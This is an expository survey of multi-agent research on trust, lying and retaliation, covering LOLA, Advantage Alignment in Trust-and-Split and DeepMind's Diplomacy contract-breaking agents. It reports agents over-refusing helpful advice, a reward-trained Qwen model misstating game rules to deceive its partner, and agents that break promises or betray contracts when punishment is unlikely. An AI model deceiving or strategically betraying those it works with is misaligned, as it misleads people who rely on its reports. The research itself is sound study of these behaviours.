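A receiver that rejects nearly everything will reject most lies, so its record against lies alone is weak evidence of good judgement. *CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) measures both kinds of mistake, believing lies and rejecting truths, in a simulation of a simplified New York. There, 150 language-model agents try to reach a destination while avoiding billboards, and 100 others try to persuade them to pass one. The travellers don't know which group another agent belongs to.

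Gullibility is the share of misleading suggestions that a traveller follows on its next move. Over-refusal is the share of helpful suggestions from other travellers that the traveller doesn't follow. Sinha and colleagues trained both groups repeatedly on the results of earlier runs.

| | Before training | Run with fewest billboard visits | Run with most arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gullibility | 6.6% | 6.1% | 7.3% |
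| Over-refusal | 88.2% | 83.1% | 83.5% |
| Travellers that visited a billboard | 76.0% | 70.7% | 76.0% |
| Travellers that reached their destination | 46.0% | 44.7% | 57.3% |

Before training, the travellers followed about 12% of helpful suggestions and 7% of misleading ones, so they ignored nearly all advice. In the two later runs shown, training raised the rate for helpful suggestions to between 16% and 17% and barely changed the rate for misleading ones, so the travellers became slightly better at telling the two apart. Some refusals may have been sensible, because the measure counts any move other than the suggested one as a refusal, even if the traveller had a better route.

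About 85% of the travellers that initially rejected a misleading suggestion still ended up at a billboard. The share was 57% among those that had contact with a misleading agent once and 95% among those that had contact several times. Longer journeys give travellers more chances both to meet such agents and to pass a billboard, so repeated persuasion may explain only part of the difference.

Agents can also be too cautious when they respond to real evidence. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, gave seven models 324 scenarios with unreliable partners, for which they could calculate the best choice. In one scenario, the best choice was to keep the basic contract after a partner succeeded and to tie pay to performance after it failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 tied pay to performance even after a success, and bought a guarantee after a failure. Most of the models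 also paid for checks on a partner's work that were not worth the price. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at every stage in 97% of the scenarios, so a language model can avoid these errors.

### When corrupted messages spoil coordination

A group can get poor results even when its members still trust each other. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) had groups of five language-model agents play a stag hunt that needed at least three stag hunters. Each stag hunter earned 4 if the hunt succeeded and 0 if it failed, while each hare hunter always earned 2. The agents announced their choices in turn. The simulator reversed some agents' choices and added a plausible justification, and the other agents saw only the reversed version.

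When the simulator reversed one agent's choices, 97% of hunts succeeded. When it reversed four agents' choices, only 12% did. But the agents' original choices would have provided enough stag hunters in 78% of those hunts, so most of the drop came directly from the reversals. For example, if all five agents choose stag and the simulator reverses four of those choices, only one stag hunter is left.

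Agents were about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag when all the announcements they saw were for stag than when none were. This was reasonable because the simulator reversed the actions as well as the announcements, so an announcement of hare misrepresented the sender's choice but correctly predicted its action. Measuring the effect of false messages alone would require altering the announcements but not the actions, which Liu and colleagues left to future work.

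### Ignoring one sender or the whole channel

Suppose B hears equally often from ten senders in the running example, and six of them always lie. If B can't tell which ones lie, it earns 1.2 on average by acting on every report, slightly more than the 1 it would get by ignoring everyone. If B knows who the liars are, it can ignore only them and earn 1.8. With eight liars, B earns 0.6 by believing everyone, 1 by ignoring everyone, and 1.4 by ignoring only the liars. Even when most senders lie, B therefore does best by identifying the liars, if it can, and listening to the rest.

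A receiver needs evidence about a particular sender to justify ignoring it. Reports contradicted by later facts and broken promises are good evidence once there are too many for honest error to be a likely explanation. Some agents for the board game Diplomacy are stricter and stop negotiating with a player that breaks an agreement. The receiver must also be sure who sent the messages. A strange message is a reason to check, but not enough to conclude that the sender is lying, since the most honest agent in the reputation game often seemed the least plausible.

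In Sarker and colleagues' negotiations, a deal needed only four of the five votes, so the honest parties could discount the saboteur and still pass one. Trust scores significantly increased the number of deals only when the agents also had instructions for using them. With those instructions, agents running on Grok 4.1 Fast reached agreement in 68.5% of negotiations in one setting, up from 45.5% without trust scores. Random scores with the same instructions gave 55.5%, so much of the gain seems to have come from knowing whom to distrust.

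Ignoring the whole channel requires evidence about messages in general. A few proven liars are not enough, and neither is a run of bad results that might have another cause. In the running example, ignoring the channel makes sense if B can't identify the senders and fewer than a third of all reports are true. It also makes sense if every sender would gain by lying and has nothing to lose later, as in a round that everyone knows is the last.

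If B stops believing A, it can also miss evidence that A has become honest. When B can test A's reports only by acting on them, it must sometimes take that risk to find out whether A has changed.

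## Answering a lie with a lie, and learning to reciprocate

A victim that stops listening also loses any true reports the deceiver might still send. It can instead keep listening and send a false report of its own. Suppose A lies in one round of the running example, B answers with one false report in the next, and both act on everything they hear. A then earns 5 in the first round and 0 in the second, instead of 3 in each. It gains 2 and loses 3 a round later, so the reply deters the lie when 3δ ≥ 2, or when the discount factor δ is at least 2/3.

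While both agents keep listening, a lie always earns its sender 2 more than the truth would and earns the receiver 3 less. If every lie brings a lie in return a round later, each lie is worth 2 − 3δ to its sender, whether it lies once or all the time. The deceived agent also recovers part of its loss, because lying in return earns it 5 instead of 3.

### If the liar stops listening

The threat works only if A acts on B's reply and reports truthfully in the same round. But if A knows that B noticed the lie, A can expect a false report and ignore it. The table gives A's payoff in the round when B lies back.

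| What A does | B still acts on A's reports | B ignores A's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on B's report and tells the truth | 0 | 0 |
| Acts on B's report and lies | 2 | 0 |
| Ignores B's report and tells the truth | 1 | 1 |
| Ignores B's report and lies | 3 | 1 |

If B lies back but still listens to A, A does best to ignore B and lie again. A then earns 3, the same as it would have earned by being honest, and keeps the whole gain from its first lie. If both continue, A earns 3 in every later round and B earns 0, which is less than B would get by ignoring everyone. So B has to stop listening when it lies back.

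When B lies back, A earns at most 1, but one round of this, like one round of babbling, is too little to deter a lie. B therefore has to keep lying until A makes amends by knowingly acting on a false report. B can tell from its own bonus when A has done this. If A holds out for another round, it gains 1 now but loses 3 in the next round, so it gives in if δ is at least 1/3. By then the false report deceives nobody and serves as a penalty that A accepts voluntarily.

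### Agents built to lie back

An early simulation shows that answering lies with lies can protect communication. In *Self-Interested Agents Can Bootstrap Symbolic Communication If They Punish Cheaters*, Wang and Steels studied ten agents that had to invent names for ten objects while some of them had reason to mislead others. In each game, a sender knows which of two objects hides a prize and names one of them to a receiver. If the sender is honest and the receiver finds the prize, each earns 0.6. If the sender names the wrong object, the receiver earns 1 if it finds the prize anyway, the sender earns 1 if it doesn't, and the loser earns 0.

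Each agent records which of the others it regards as cooperative. It tells those agents the truth and believes them, and it lies to the rest and disbelieves them. Wang and Steels programmed this rule, so the agents did not learn to retaliate.

Disbelief is more effective in this game than in the running example, because there are only two objects and a receiver that expects a lie can pick the other one. When two agents distrust each other, the sender lies, and the receiver doesn't believe it and wins. Since the game assigns roles at random, each agent wins about half the games and averages about 0.5 a game, not much less than the 0.6 of an honest pair.

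Agents that retaliated against lies reached complete agreement on the names after about 5,000 games, although many pairs were still lying to each other. The group never agreed when receivers believed everyone, because misunderstood messages left many words with several meanings. The group could cope with one agent that lied whenever it was the sender, but three such agents made agreement much harder.

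The receivers in this simulation couldn't tell a lie from a word they had misunderstood, since both could leave them with nothing. As a result, pairs kept moving in and out of cooperation.

### How one misread message starts a cycle

The best-known rule for reciprocity is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, Anatol Rapoport suggested it, and it became famous by winning Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. In the running example, an agent following tit-for-tat would report truthfully at first and then lie whenever its partner's last report was false.

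Suppose both agents follow this rule strictly and act on everything they hear. In the first round, B mistakes a true report from A for a lie.

| Round | A sends | B sends | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a true report, which B misreads | a true report | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | a true report | a lie | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | a lie | a true report | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | a true report | a lie | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | a lie | a true report | 5 | 0 |

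From the second round on, each agent punishes the other for the previous punishment, so each averages 2.5 a round instead of 3. They do even worse if each ignores the reports it expects to be false. The liar then earns 3 without a bonus and the other agent earns 1, so both average 2.

*Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) attributes such cycles to tit-for-tat's vulnerability to error. A second misreading can end the cycle, but it is just as likely to make both agents lie in every round, which earns them 2 each per round. If agents are as likely to mistake a lie for the truth as the reverse, each lies in half of all rounds in the long run. Their average payoff is then 2.5 however rare the misreadings are, because fewer errors only make each phase last longer. A rule that forgives some lies, for example by retaliating only after two in a row, is less vulnerable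 to such errors.

Language-model agents can fall into a similar cycle without being told to play tit-for-tat. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* describes a 30-round prisoner's dilemma between two agents that could not send messages. In each round, an agent's action had a 10% chance of being reversed. The agents cooperated until one defected in round 6 to probe the other's strategy. Each then responded to the other's latest move, so one returned to cooperation just as the other retaliated. By round 20, both had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and they defected until the end. Mutual defection earned them only 1 a round, while alternating would have earned them 2.5 in this game too.

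### Do trained agents lie in revenge?

There is almost no direct evidence that agents learn to send false messages because a partner has deceived them, and no experiment so far has shown it clearly.

Two agents that lie to each other are not necessarily retaliating. Independent learners in the running example both come to send false reports, but each would do so with an honest partner too. When the lies stop working, the channel is no longer useful, but neither agent has punished the other. To identify retaliation, a researcher would have to compare what the same agent sends after its partner lies with what it sends after its partner reports honestly. A retaliating agent should go back to telling the truth with an honest partner, while an agent that has learned that lying increases its reward should keep lying.

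Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiment with a selfish agent on a cooperative team shows how easy it is to confuse self-protection with retaliation. The team's recovery, which they describe with the proverb "fool me once, shame on you", came from learning to act differently on the messages it received. This protected the team whether or not it also punished the liar. The agents broadcast their messages, so a false one aimed at the selfish agent would also have misled their teammates.

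Language-model agents do retaliate, but the clearest cases involve actions rather than messages. In one test from *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents each chose a number, and a higher number cut into the other's profit. When the researchers forced one agent up to 5.625, its partner retaliated with 5.0. When they brought it down to 2.5, the partner reciprocated by going back to 3.75.

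In *Multi-Level Analysis*, agents played a prisoner's dilemma with messages. Those with a deceptive persona broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, while those with a neutral persona broke only 1.1% across games against all kinds of partner. If the neutral agents had often answered false promises with false promises, their rate would probably be much higher. They seem to have retaliated by defecting without pretending they would cooperate.

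Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, came closer to a direct test. Their agents competed for resources, could attack their neighbours, and declared their next attack beforehand. Some made false declarations even without permission to lie. In one version, agents also learned how well each neighbour's past declarations had matched its actions, which gave them the information needed to lie selectively to liars. Providing these records, and information about the state of the shared environment, reduced ecological depletion. But that result doesn't show whether agents lied more often to neighbours that had lied to them.

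Shi and colleagues' repeated games could also help show whether agents answer a lie with a lie, because the agents see every announcement and action after each round. Shi and colleagues mainly compare broken promises across games, models and rounds. To find out whether agents lie in return, they would need to compare agents whose partner had just misled them with agents whose partner had not.

### Why independent learning misses reciprocity

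An agent needs only a short memory to reciprocate, so a lack of memory can't fully explain why learning agents rarely do it. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) gave two agents enough memory for tit-for-tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent's policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each combination of moves in the previous round. Each agent scored −1 if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 0 and the other scored −3.

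Independent learners ended up defecting almost every round, averaging −1.98 a round. Each agent treats its partner's current policy as fixed when it adjusts its own. If the partner doesn't yet respond to how it is treated, defecting earns 1 more whatever the partner does. Both agents therefore learn to defect before either has learned to punish defection. Once both always defect, neither gains by reciprocating alone.

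Foerster and colleagues' method, called LOLA, takes into account that the partner is learning too. Write θ_A and θ_B for the two agents' policy parameters, and V_A and V_B for the total rewards they expect. An independent learner adjusts θ_A to raise V_A(θ_A, θ_B). LOLA assumes that B is about to take a small learning step Δθ_B in whatever direction raises V_B, and adjusts θ_A to raise

V_A(θ_A, θ_B + Δθ_B) ≈ V_A(θ_A, θ_B) + Δθ_B · ∂V_A/∂θ_B.

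In the last term, Δθ_B is the change in B's policy and ∂V_A/∂θ_B is how such a change affects A. A can influence Δθ_B because B's incentives depend on how A responds to B. If A defects after B defects, B's next learning step moves it towards cooperation, which benefits A. LOLA therefore rewards A for retaliating.

Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round and played tit-for-tat 81% of the time. When a LOLA agent faced an independent learner, it earned −1.28 and its partner earned −1.54, so each agent had reason to adopt the method. In a more complex game, a red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins, and each loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. Independent learners took coins regardless of colour, whereas about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were of their own colour. That share fell to about 60% when they had to estimate the other agent's parameters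 from its behaviour.

LOLA also treats the partner as an ordinary independent learner, which is wrong when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent tries to shape the other's learning without allowing for the other's attempts to shape its own. LOLA also needs too much computation for language models, since the amount grows with the square of the number of parameters.

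### A game in which honesty is worth a lot

Language models start out with human-like habits of cooperation, and *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this helps them avoid this failure. The paper introduces a repeated game called Trust-and-Split, in which two agents divide ten coins each round.

Each agent privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other agent values each coin at 1. The agents take turns sending one message each, then simultaneously request a number of coins. If the requests total ten or fewer, each agent gets what it asked for. Otherwise, the game divides the coins in proportion to the requests. At the end of the round, both agents see both hands and both requests, so each can check what the other told it.

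Both agents do best in the long run if they report their hands honestly and always give all the coins to the one with the upper hand. The pair then earns 100 a round, or 50 each on average if they have the upper hand equally often. If both always ask for everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 to the agent with the upper hand and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5 each.

The agent with the lower hand has a reason to cheat in any single round. The table is based on the assumption that this agent's partner asks for all ten coins unless the partner believes a lie.

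| What the agent with the lower hand does | It earns | Its partner earns |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth and asks for nothing | 0 | 100 |
| Asks for all ten coins | 5 | 50 |
| Claims the upper hand, and its partner believes it and asks for nothing | 10 | 0 |

A successful lie raises the liar's payoff by only 10 and lowers the partner's by 100. If a lie led to greedy play forever, the liar would lose an average of 22.5 in every later round, which is enough to deter lying when the discount factor δ is above about 0.31. Piche and colleagues used 0.96, well above this threshold, so this punishment would make honesty the better strategy.

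Piche and colleagues used independent learning to train models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families against copies of themselves, and all of them still ended up at the greedy payoff. The Qwen models earned more for a short time before dropping to that payoff, while the Llama and Gemma models went straight to greedy play. Training also led to greedy play in a prisoner's dilemma, where every model had started out more cooperative, and in a game of dividing hats, books and balls without messages.

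The greedy agents in Trust-and-Split often told the truth about their hands and then asked for every coin. If a partner always asks for ten coins, an agent with the lower hand gets five whatever it says, so it gains nothing by lying. The messages were accurate but had no effect on the division, so a study that measured only their truth would have missed the failure of communication.

The messages changed when the partner was willing to act on them. Piche and colleagues trained a small, 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen model began to earn more at its partner's expense, sometimes by misstating the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it said that scissors beat rock, and that it therefore valued the coins more and GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B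 accepted this, although anyone who knows the game could have seen that it was false. In one such exchange, it reasoned about arithmetic and did not consider that its partner might be lying.

GPT-5 nano, also at low reasoning effort, fell for the same trick in a single training run. Both results show that training on reward alone can produce false messages when a partner believes them, even if the partner sees the true hands after every round. We can't tell from them how a stronger model, or the same model with more time to reason, would do.

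### How Advantage Alignment teaches reciprocity

To train agents that reciprocate, Piche and colleagues adapted a method that Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues developed for small neural networks in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024). The method aims for the same effect as LOLA without having to simulate the partner's learning step.

The method uses each agent's advantage, which is the total reward the agent can expect after both agents have acted in a round, minus what it expected before. Let aₜ and bₜ be the advantages of A and B in round t. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes A's action in round t more likely if aₜ is positive and less likely if it is negative. This is independent learning, because it takes B's choices as given.

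Duque and colleagues assume instead that B tends to choose the actions from which it expects the most reward. B chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the total reward B expects from that action and a higher β means that B favours actions with higher Q more strongly. Q depends partly on how A will treat B in later rounds, so A can influence what B does now by changing its own policy.

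If B's choice in round k was good for A, aₖ is positive, and A benefits if B makes that choice more often. The logarithm of the choice's probability is βQ plus a constant for the situation, so A can make the choice more likely by raising its Q. The constant has no effect because A's advantages average zero in any given situation. A raises Q by treating B better in the rounds after k, and bₜ indicates whether A's action in a later round t was good for B. Each earlier round k therefore adds aₖ × bₜ to how strongly training reinforces A's action in round t. If B's choice was bad for A, aₖ is negative, and training favors treating B worse.

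Adding up the earlier rounds, with more weight on recent ones, gives the quantity that replaces aₜ in training:

aₜ + βδ × (δaₜ₋₁ + δ²aₜ₋₂ + δ³aₜ₋₃ + …) × bₜ.

The first term, aₜ, is A's own interest in the action. The sum in brackets is A's recent experience with B, and bₜ is the action's effect on B. The researchers choose β, which sets the weight of the whole extra term. If β is zero, only independent learning remains.

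| | A's action helps B (bₜ above 0) | A's action hurts B (bₜ below 0) |
|---|---|---|
| A has recently done better than expected | The extra term makes it more likely | The extra term makes it less likely |
| A has recently done worse than expected | The extra term makes it less likely | The extra term makes it more likely |

To simplify, suppose advantages in the running example reflect only the rewards of a single round, with β = 1 and δ = 0.9. A tells a lie that raises its own reward by 2 and lowers B's by 3. If B deceived A in the round before, and A's reward was 3 lower than expected, the sum in brackets is −2.7. The extra term is then 0.9 × (−2.7) × (−3), or about 7.3, and the total for the lie is about 9.3. If A's reward in the round before was instead 1 higher than expected, the sum is 0.9, the extra term is about −2.4, and the total is about −0.4. The lie is thus strongly encouraged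 after a betrayal and slightly discouraged after good treatment. Under independent learning, the total would be 2 in both cases.

Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's extra term also multiplies the two agents' advantages, although it weights them differently. The same is true of *LOQA* (2024), the method that led to Advantage Alignment. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment learned a policy close to tit-for-tat in a 16-round prisoner's dilemma.

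Duque and colleagues also prove that the extra term is zero if the agents are already in equilibrium. This keeps the method from disturbing stable cooperation. But mutual greed is also an equilibrium, so the extra term doesn't push agents that have fully settled into it towards cooperation.

### What the trained agents learned

Piche and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with Advantage Alignment in eight runs. They compared these aligned agents with greedy agents, which learned independently, and with unconditional cooperators, which trained to maximise the sum of both agents' rewards. The table gives the average reward per round in Trust-and-Split.

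| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator and cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Aligned and aligned | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Aligned and cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Aligned and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The cooperators did very well together but had no defence against greedy agents, against whom they earned even less than they could have guaranteed themselves. A cooperator that always asked for all ten coins when it had the upper hand would have averaged at least 25, so these agents must sometimes have asked for too little.

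Against a cooperator, a greedy agent earned 50.6, hardly more than the 49.9 earned by another cooperator. Against an aligned agent, a greedy agent earned 30.0 and an unconditional cooperator earned 37.1, so cooperating was better. When Piche and colleagues used independent learning to train new agents against fixed aligned agents, the new agents learned to cooperate. Agents can thus learn to cooperate through independent learning when their partner already reciprocates, but this training doesn't produce the reciprocity itself.

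The aligned agents took advantage of cooperators to some extent, earning 44.9 while the cooperators earned 37.1. Against greedy agents they earned 26.2, slightly less than the 27.5 a greedy agent would have earned.

Their average of 41.6 with each other includes two runs, out of eight, in which the agents ended up at the greedy payoff. If those two runs averaged 27.5, the other six must have averaged about 46, closer to the maximum of 50. Piche and colleagues trace those two failures to a growing mismatch between the probabilities the model used to generate its text and those used in training. The mismatch led to poor updates, and the agents increasingly failed to follow the required format.

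Advantage Alignment needed two additions to work reliably with language models. First, agents played about half of their training games against earlier versions of themselves, so that they didn't adapt only to their latest opponent. Second, they played several games with the same sequence of hands, and each game was judged against the average of the others to remove the effect of lucky hands. Piche and colleagues removed each component in turn, with three runs per test.

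| | Prisoner's dilemma | Dividing items without messages | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without earlier versions as opponents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without comparing games with the same hands | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the extra term (β = 0) | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
| Payoff of greedy play | 1.0 | 82.5 | 27.5 |

Only the extra term was necessary in all three games. The earlier opponents mattered most when agents divided items without messages. The comparison between games with the same hands mattered most in Trust-and-Split, where hidden hands and free-form messages make rewards vary so much that an agent can easily mistake luck for a good decision. If β, which sets the size of the extra term, is too large, agents can increase the term by doing badly themselves, because a negative record multiplied by harm to the partner is positive.

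The method may not transfer easily to other models. Piche and colleagues tried it on Olmo 3, a model from another family, with the settings they had used for Qwen. All three runs broke down after about 400 steps, and the output became malformed. Training also requires access to both agents' rewards, which developers of competing agents may not want to share, although the finished agent doesn't need that access.

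None of this shows that the aligned agents learned to lie back. In Piche and colleagues' example of punishment in Trust-and-Split, an agent called Bob has the lower hand and makes a greedy proposal. Its aligned partner, Alice, makes a greedy proposal in round 7 and returns to cooperating in round 9, after Bob has done so. Both the offence and the punishment were demands for coins, not lies. The training rule doesn't favour greedy proposals over lies as a punishment, because it gives the same credit to every word an agent produces in a turn, so it could also have reinforced a false message that hurt Bob.

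The experiment came closest to answering a lie with a lie with a model without such training. In Trust-and-Split, Piche and colleagues told this model to lie about its hand and ask for all ten coins whenever its partner had lied or been greedy in the previous round. They gave it similar instructions for the other two games. The prompted model reciprocated in the prisoner's dilemma but did not achieve robust cooperation in Trust-and-Split.

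## Penalising the liar

Disbelief and lying back both damage the channel that the agents need, whereas a penalty can leave it intact.

Suppose B can fine A in the round after a lie. A gains 2 by lying and pays a fine F one round later, which is worth δF at the time of the lie. The fine therefore deters the lie if F is at least 2/δ. If B notices a lie only with probability q, F must be at least 2/(qδ).

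| Chance that B notices the lie | Smallest fine that deters it, δ = 0.9 | Smallest fine that deters it, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 22.2 | 40 |

If B notices only one lie in ten, the threat of babbling can't deter A at either discount factor, because even permanent babbling lowers a liar's payoff by only 2 a round. A fine can be any size, and it also does less harm after honest mistakes. If A misreads its fact once in a hundred rounds, the smallest effective fine lowers its average payoff by about 0.02 a round, whereas the grim trigger would eventually end cooperation.

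These figures assume that A has to pay. Suppose instead that A can refuse, and that the agents then babble forever. A will pay only if the fine is no more than the relationship is worth to it, which is 2/(1 − δ). A fine of 2/δ is within that limit only if δ is at least 1/2, the same patience that the grim trigger requires. A voluntary fine does less harm than babbling, but deterring an agent that the threat of babbling wouldn't deter requires an enforceable fine.

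### Who pays for the fine

Imposing a fine usually lowers the punisher's own payoff too. The fine doesn't recover the 3 that B has already lost to the lie, so B gains only if the fine changes what A does next. If an unpunished lie would end honest communication for good, B would lose 2 in every later round by letting it pass, so with δ = 0.9 it would be worth giving up as much as 18 to impose the fine. But if A would go back to being honest anyway, B does better not to impose the fine, and A may lie expecting to go unpunished.

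The problem grows with the number of victims. Suppose A sends the same report to ten agents, and any one of them can prevent A's next lie by paying 4 to fine A. The lie would cost each listener 3, so the group would save 30 by spending 4, but a listener who paid alone would spend 4 to save 3. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a second-order dilemma, in which each agent would prefer that others pay for enforcement.

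One answer is to penalise agents that fail to penalise. The political scientist Robert Axelrod called such rules metanorms, and Warnakulasuriya (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, applies them to simulated societies of language-model agents. In the example above, if it is B's turn to fine A, doing so leaves B 1 worse off, so the threat of a fine slightly above 1 would be enough to make B act. But if B still refuses, another agent has to accept a loss to fine B.

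The designer of a system can also supply agents whose job is to punish. *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (1996) works out how many are needed by averaging a wrongdoer's payoff over the partners it might meet. Suppose a liar gains 2 from any partner, then loses 10 if that partner is a punisher. Lying stops being worthwhile once a fifth of the partners are punishers. Rational agents that know this won't lie, so the punishers never have to act. Agents that learn by trial and error would have to be punished some number of times before they learned this. Pittaras's proposal to reduce a betrayer's reward during training also puts the burden of punishing on the designer.

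### Contracts in Diplomacy

The most detailed study of penalties for broken promises among artificial agents is DeepMind's *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022). In Diplomacy, seven players fight over a map of Europe, and all move their armies and fleets at the same time. A unit often needs another unit's support to take a province, and that support can come from a different player. Players therefore negotiate before each turn, but the rules let them break any promise.

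Kramár and colleagues started with agents that had learned to play without communicating, first by imitating human games and then through reinforcement learning. Each agent used one neural network to suggest moves and another to estimate every player's chance of winning. The researchers froze these networks and let the agents make contracts, which are agreements between two players that limit the moves each may make in the next turn.

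They tested two negotiation protocols. Under Mutual Proposal, the only possible contract is peace. Neither player may move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre the other owns, or help anyone else do so. Supply centres are the provinces players need in order to win. The contract takes effect if both players propose it. To decide whether to propose it, an agent simulates the next turn with and without the contract and compares its estimated chances of winning.

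Under Propose-Choose, a contract specifies every move that both players will make. Each agent can propose one contract to each of the others. It then chooses one contract from all those it has sent or received, and a contract takes effect only if both parties choose it. An agent that proposes a one-sided deal will probably lose its partner to another agent. The agents therefore look for the contract that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, measured against what each could expect without it. This is called the Nash bargaining solution. For example, a contract that raises each side's chance of winning by 4 percentage points (a product of 16) beats one that raises them by 9 and 1 points (a product of 9).

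When the agents had to keep their contracts, those that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as silent ones under Propose-Choose and up to 56% more often under Mutual Proposal.

### Breaking contracts and bearing grudges

The researchers then introduced agents that could break contracts. A Simple Deviator makes contracts as an honest agent would, then chooses its moves as if it had made none. A Conditional Deviator assumes its partner will keep the contract, simulates its own options, and breaks the contract whenever the best forbidden move looks better than the best permitted one. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

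Neither kind of agent plans a betrayal before agreeing to a contract. In the terms Shi and colleagues use for language models, these agents break commitments without having a private plan that contradicts the promise. But a Conditional Deviator still benefits from being believed, because it chooses its move assuming that its partner will do as agreed.

Kramár and colleagues built two kinds of agent to resist this. Both keep their own contracts and behave normally until another player breaks a contract with them. A Binary Negotiator then makes no further contracts with that player for the rest of the game, which is a form of disbelief. A Sanctioning Agent imposes a penalty through its moves on the board. Normally it would choose the move with the highest value V_i, its own estimated chance of winning. After a breach it chooses the move that maximises

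V_i − αV_j,

where V_j is the deviator's estimated chance of winning. The number α sets how much weight the agent puts on harming the deviator. If α is 0, the agent doesn't retaliate at all, and if α is very large, it cares only about making the deviator lose. Kramár and colleagues used α = 1. The following table illustrates the choice with invented figures.

| Move | Own chance of winning | Deviator's chance of winning | Score with α = 0 | Score with α = 1 |
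|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance elsewhere | 20% | 30% | 20 | −10 |
| Attack the deviator | 17% | 20% | 17 | −3 |

With α = 1, the agent attacks, giving up 3 percentage points of its own chance of winning to take 10 from the deviator.

In games with one to six Conditional Deviators, Binary Negotiators either won more often than the deviators or considerably reduced the deviators' advantage. Sanctioning Agents were a stronger defence. When they outnumbered the deviators, a deviator won much less often than a Sanctioning Agent did. Their number probably matters because each Sanctioning Agent responds only to contracts broken with itself, so a deviator surrounded by them provokes retaliation from every partner it betrays. Sanctioning Agents also still benefited from negotiation, since they behaved like ordinary negotiators with any player that kept its contracts.

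### A deviator that waits for its moment

Conditional Deviators were easy to punish because they broke contracts for even a slight gain, often early in the game. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a Learned Deviator, which keeps its contracts until a turn when the immediate gain from breaking one is above a set threshold and the others' ability to retaliate is below another. That ability counts as low if all the agent's contract partners are weak, or if one partner is so dominant that it already has good reason to attack, because the deviator then has less to lose by provoking it. Once both conditions hold, the Learned Deviator acts as a Conditional Deviator for the rest of the game.

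The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds against six Sanctioning Agents, with over 40,000 games for each pair. The table shows the results for the best pair under each protocol.

| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts that the Learned Deviator honoured | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn in which it broke a contract | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach, in turns | 101 | 110 |
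| Share of games with a breach that it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| How much more often it won than a Sanctioning Agent, over all games | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The advantage in the last row is tiny. If the seven players' win rates add up to 100%, an edge of 1.7% means the Learned Deviator wins about 14.5% of games and each Sanctioning Agent about 14.3%. Luck could account for much of that difference, even over 40,000 games. An agent with thresholds so strict that it never broke a contract would do exactly as well as the others, so a search over many thresholds was almost certain to find some small advantage. More importantly, the best strategy the search found was to be honest nearly all the time.

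The Learned Deviator won more than half of the games in which it broke a contract, but it may already have been winning, so betrayal did not necessarily cause those wins. It broke its contracts late, when its partners could do little to stop it. Theory predicts this timing because little time is left for punishment, and human Diplomacy players sometimes do the same.

### Why the punishers may stop

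Kramár and colleagues programmed the Sanctioning Agents to retaliate rather than having them learn to do so. An agent that could choose would have reason to stop retaliating. In the illustration above, leaving the deviator alone would raise the agent's own chance of winning from 17% to 20%, and attacking can't undo the breach. The threat is useful only before anyone breaks a contract, so an agent could get its protection by behaving like a Sanctioning Agent until it had to carry out the punishment.

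This temptation grows with the number of players who break their contracts. A Sanctioning Agent rarely has to give anything up when nearly all players keep them. As more players break them, agents must give up more to penalise them, so more agents have reason to stop, which makes breaking contracts more profitable. Sanctioning Agents may also gain by breaking contracts themselves. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only near an equilibrium, meaning that an agent could still gain a little by changing its behaviour. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, cooperation can be fully stable.

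In *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, Bachrach and Kramár (2022) write that these incentives can gradually erode cooperation. They suggest that agents may need to play several games against the same opponents or use a reputation system. With either, an agent could do worse in later games if it left a breach unpunished.

### Learning agents that pay to fine others

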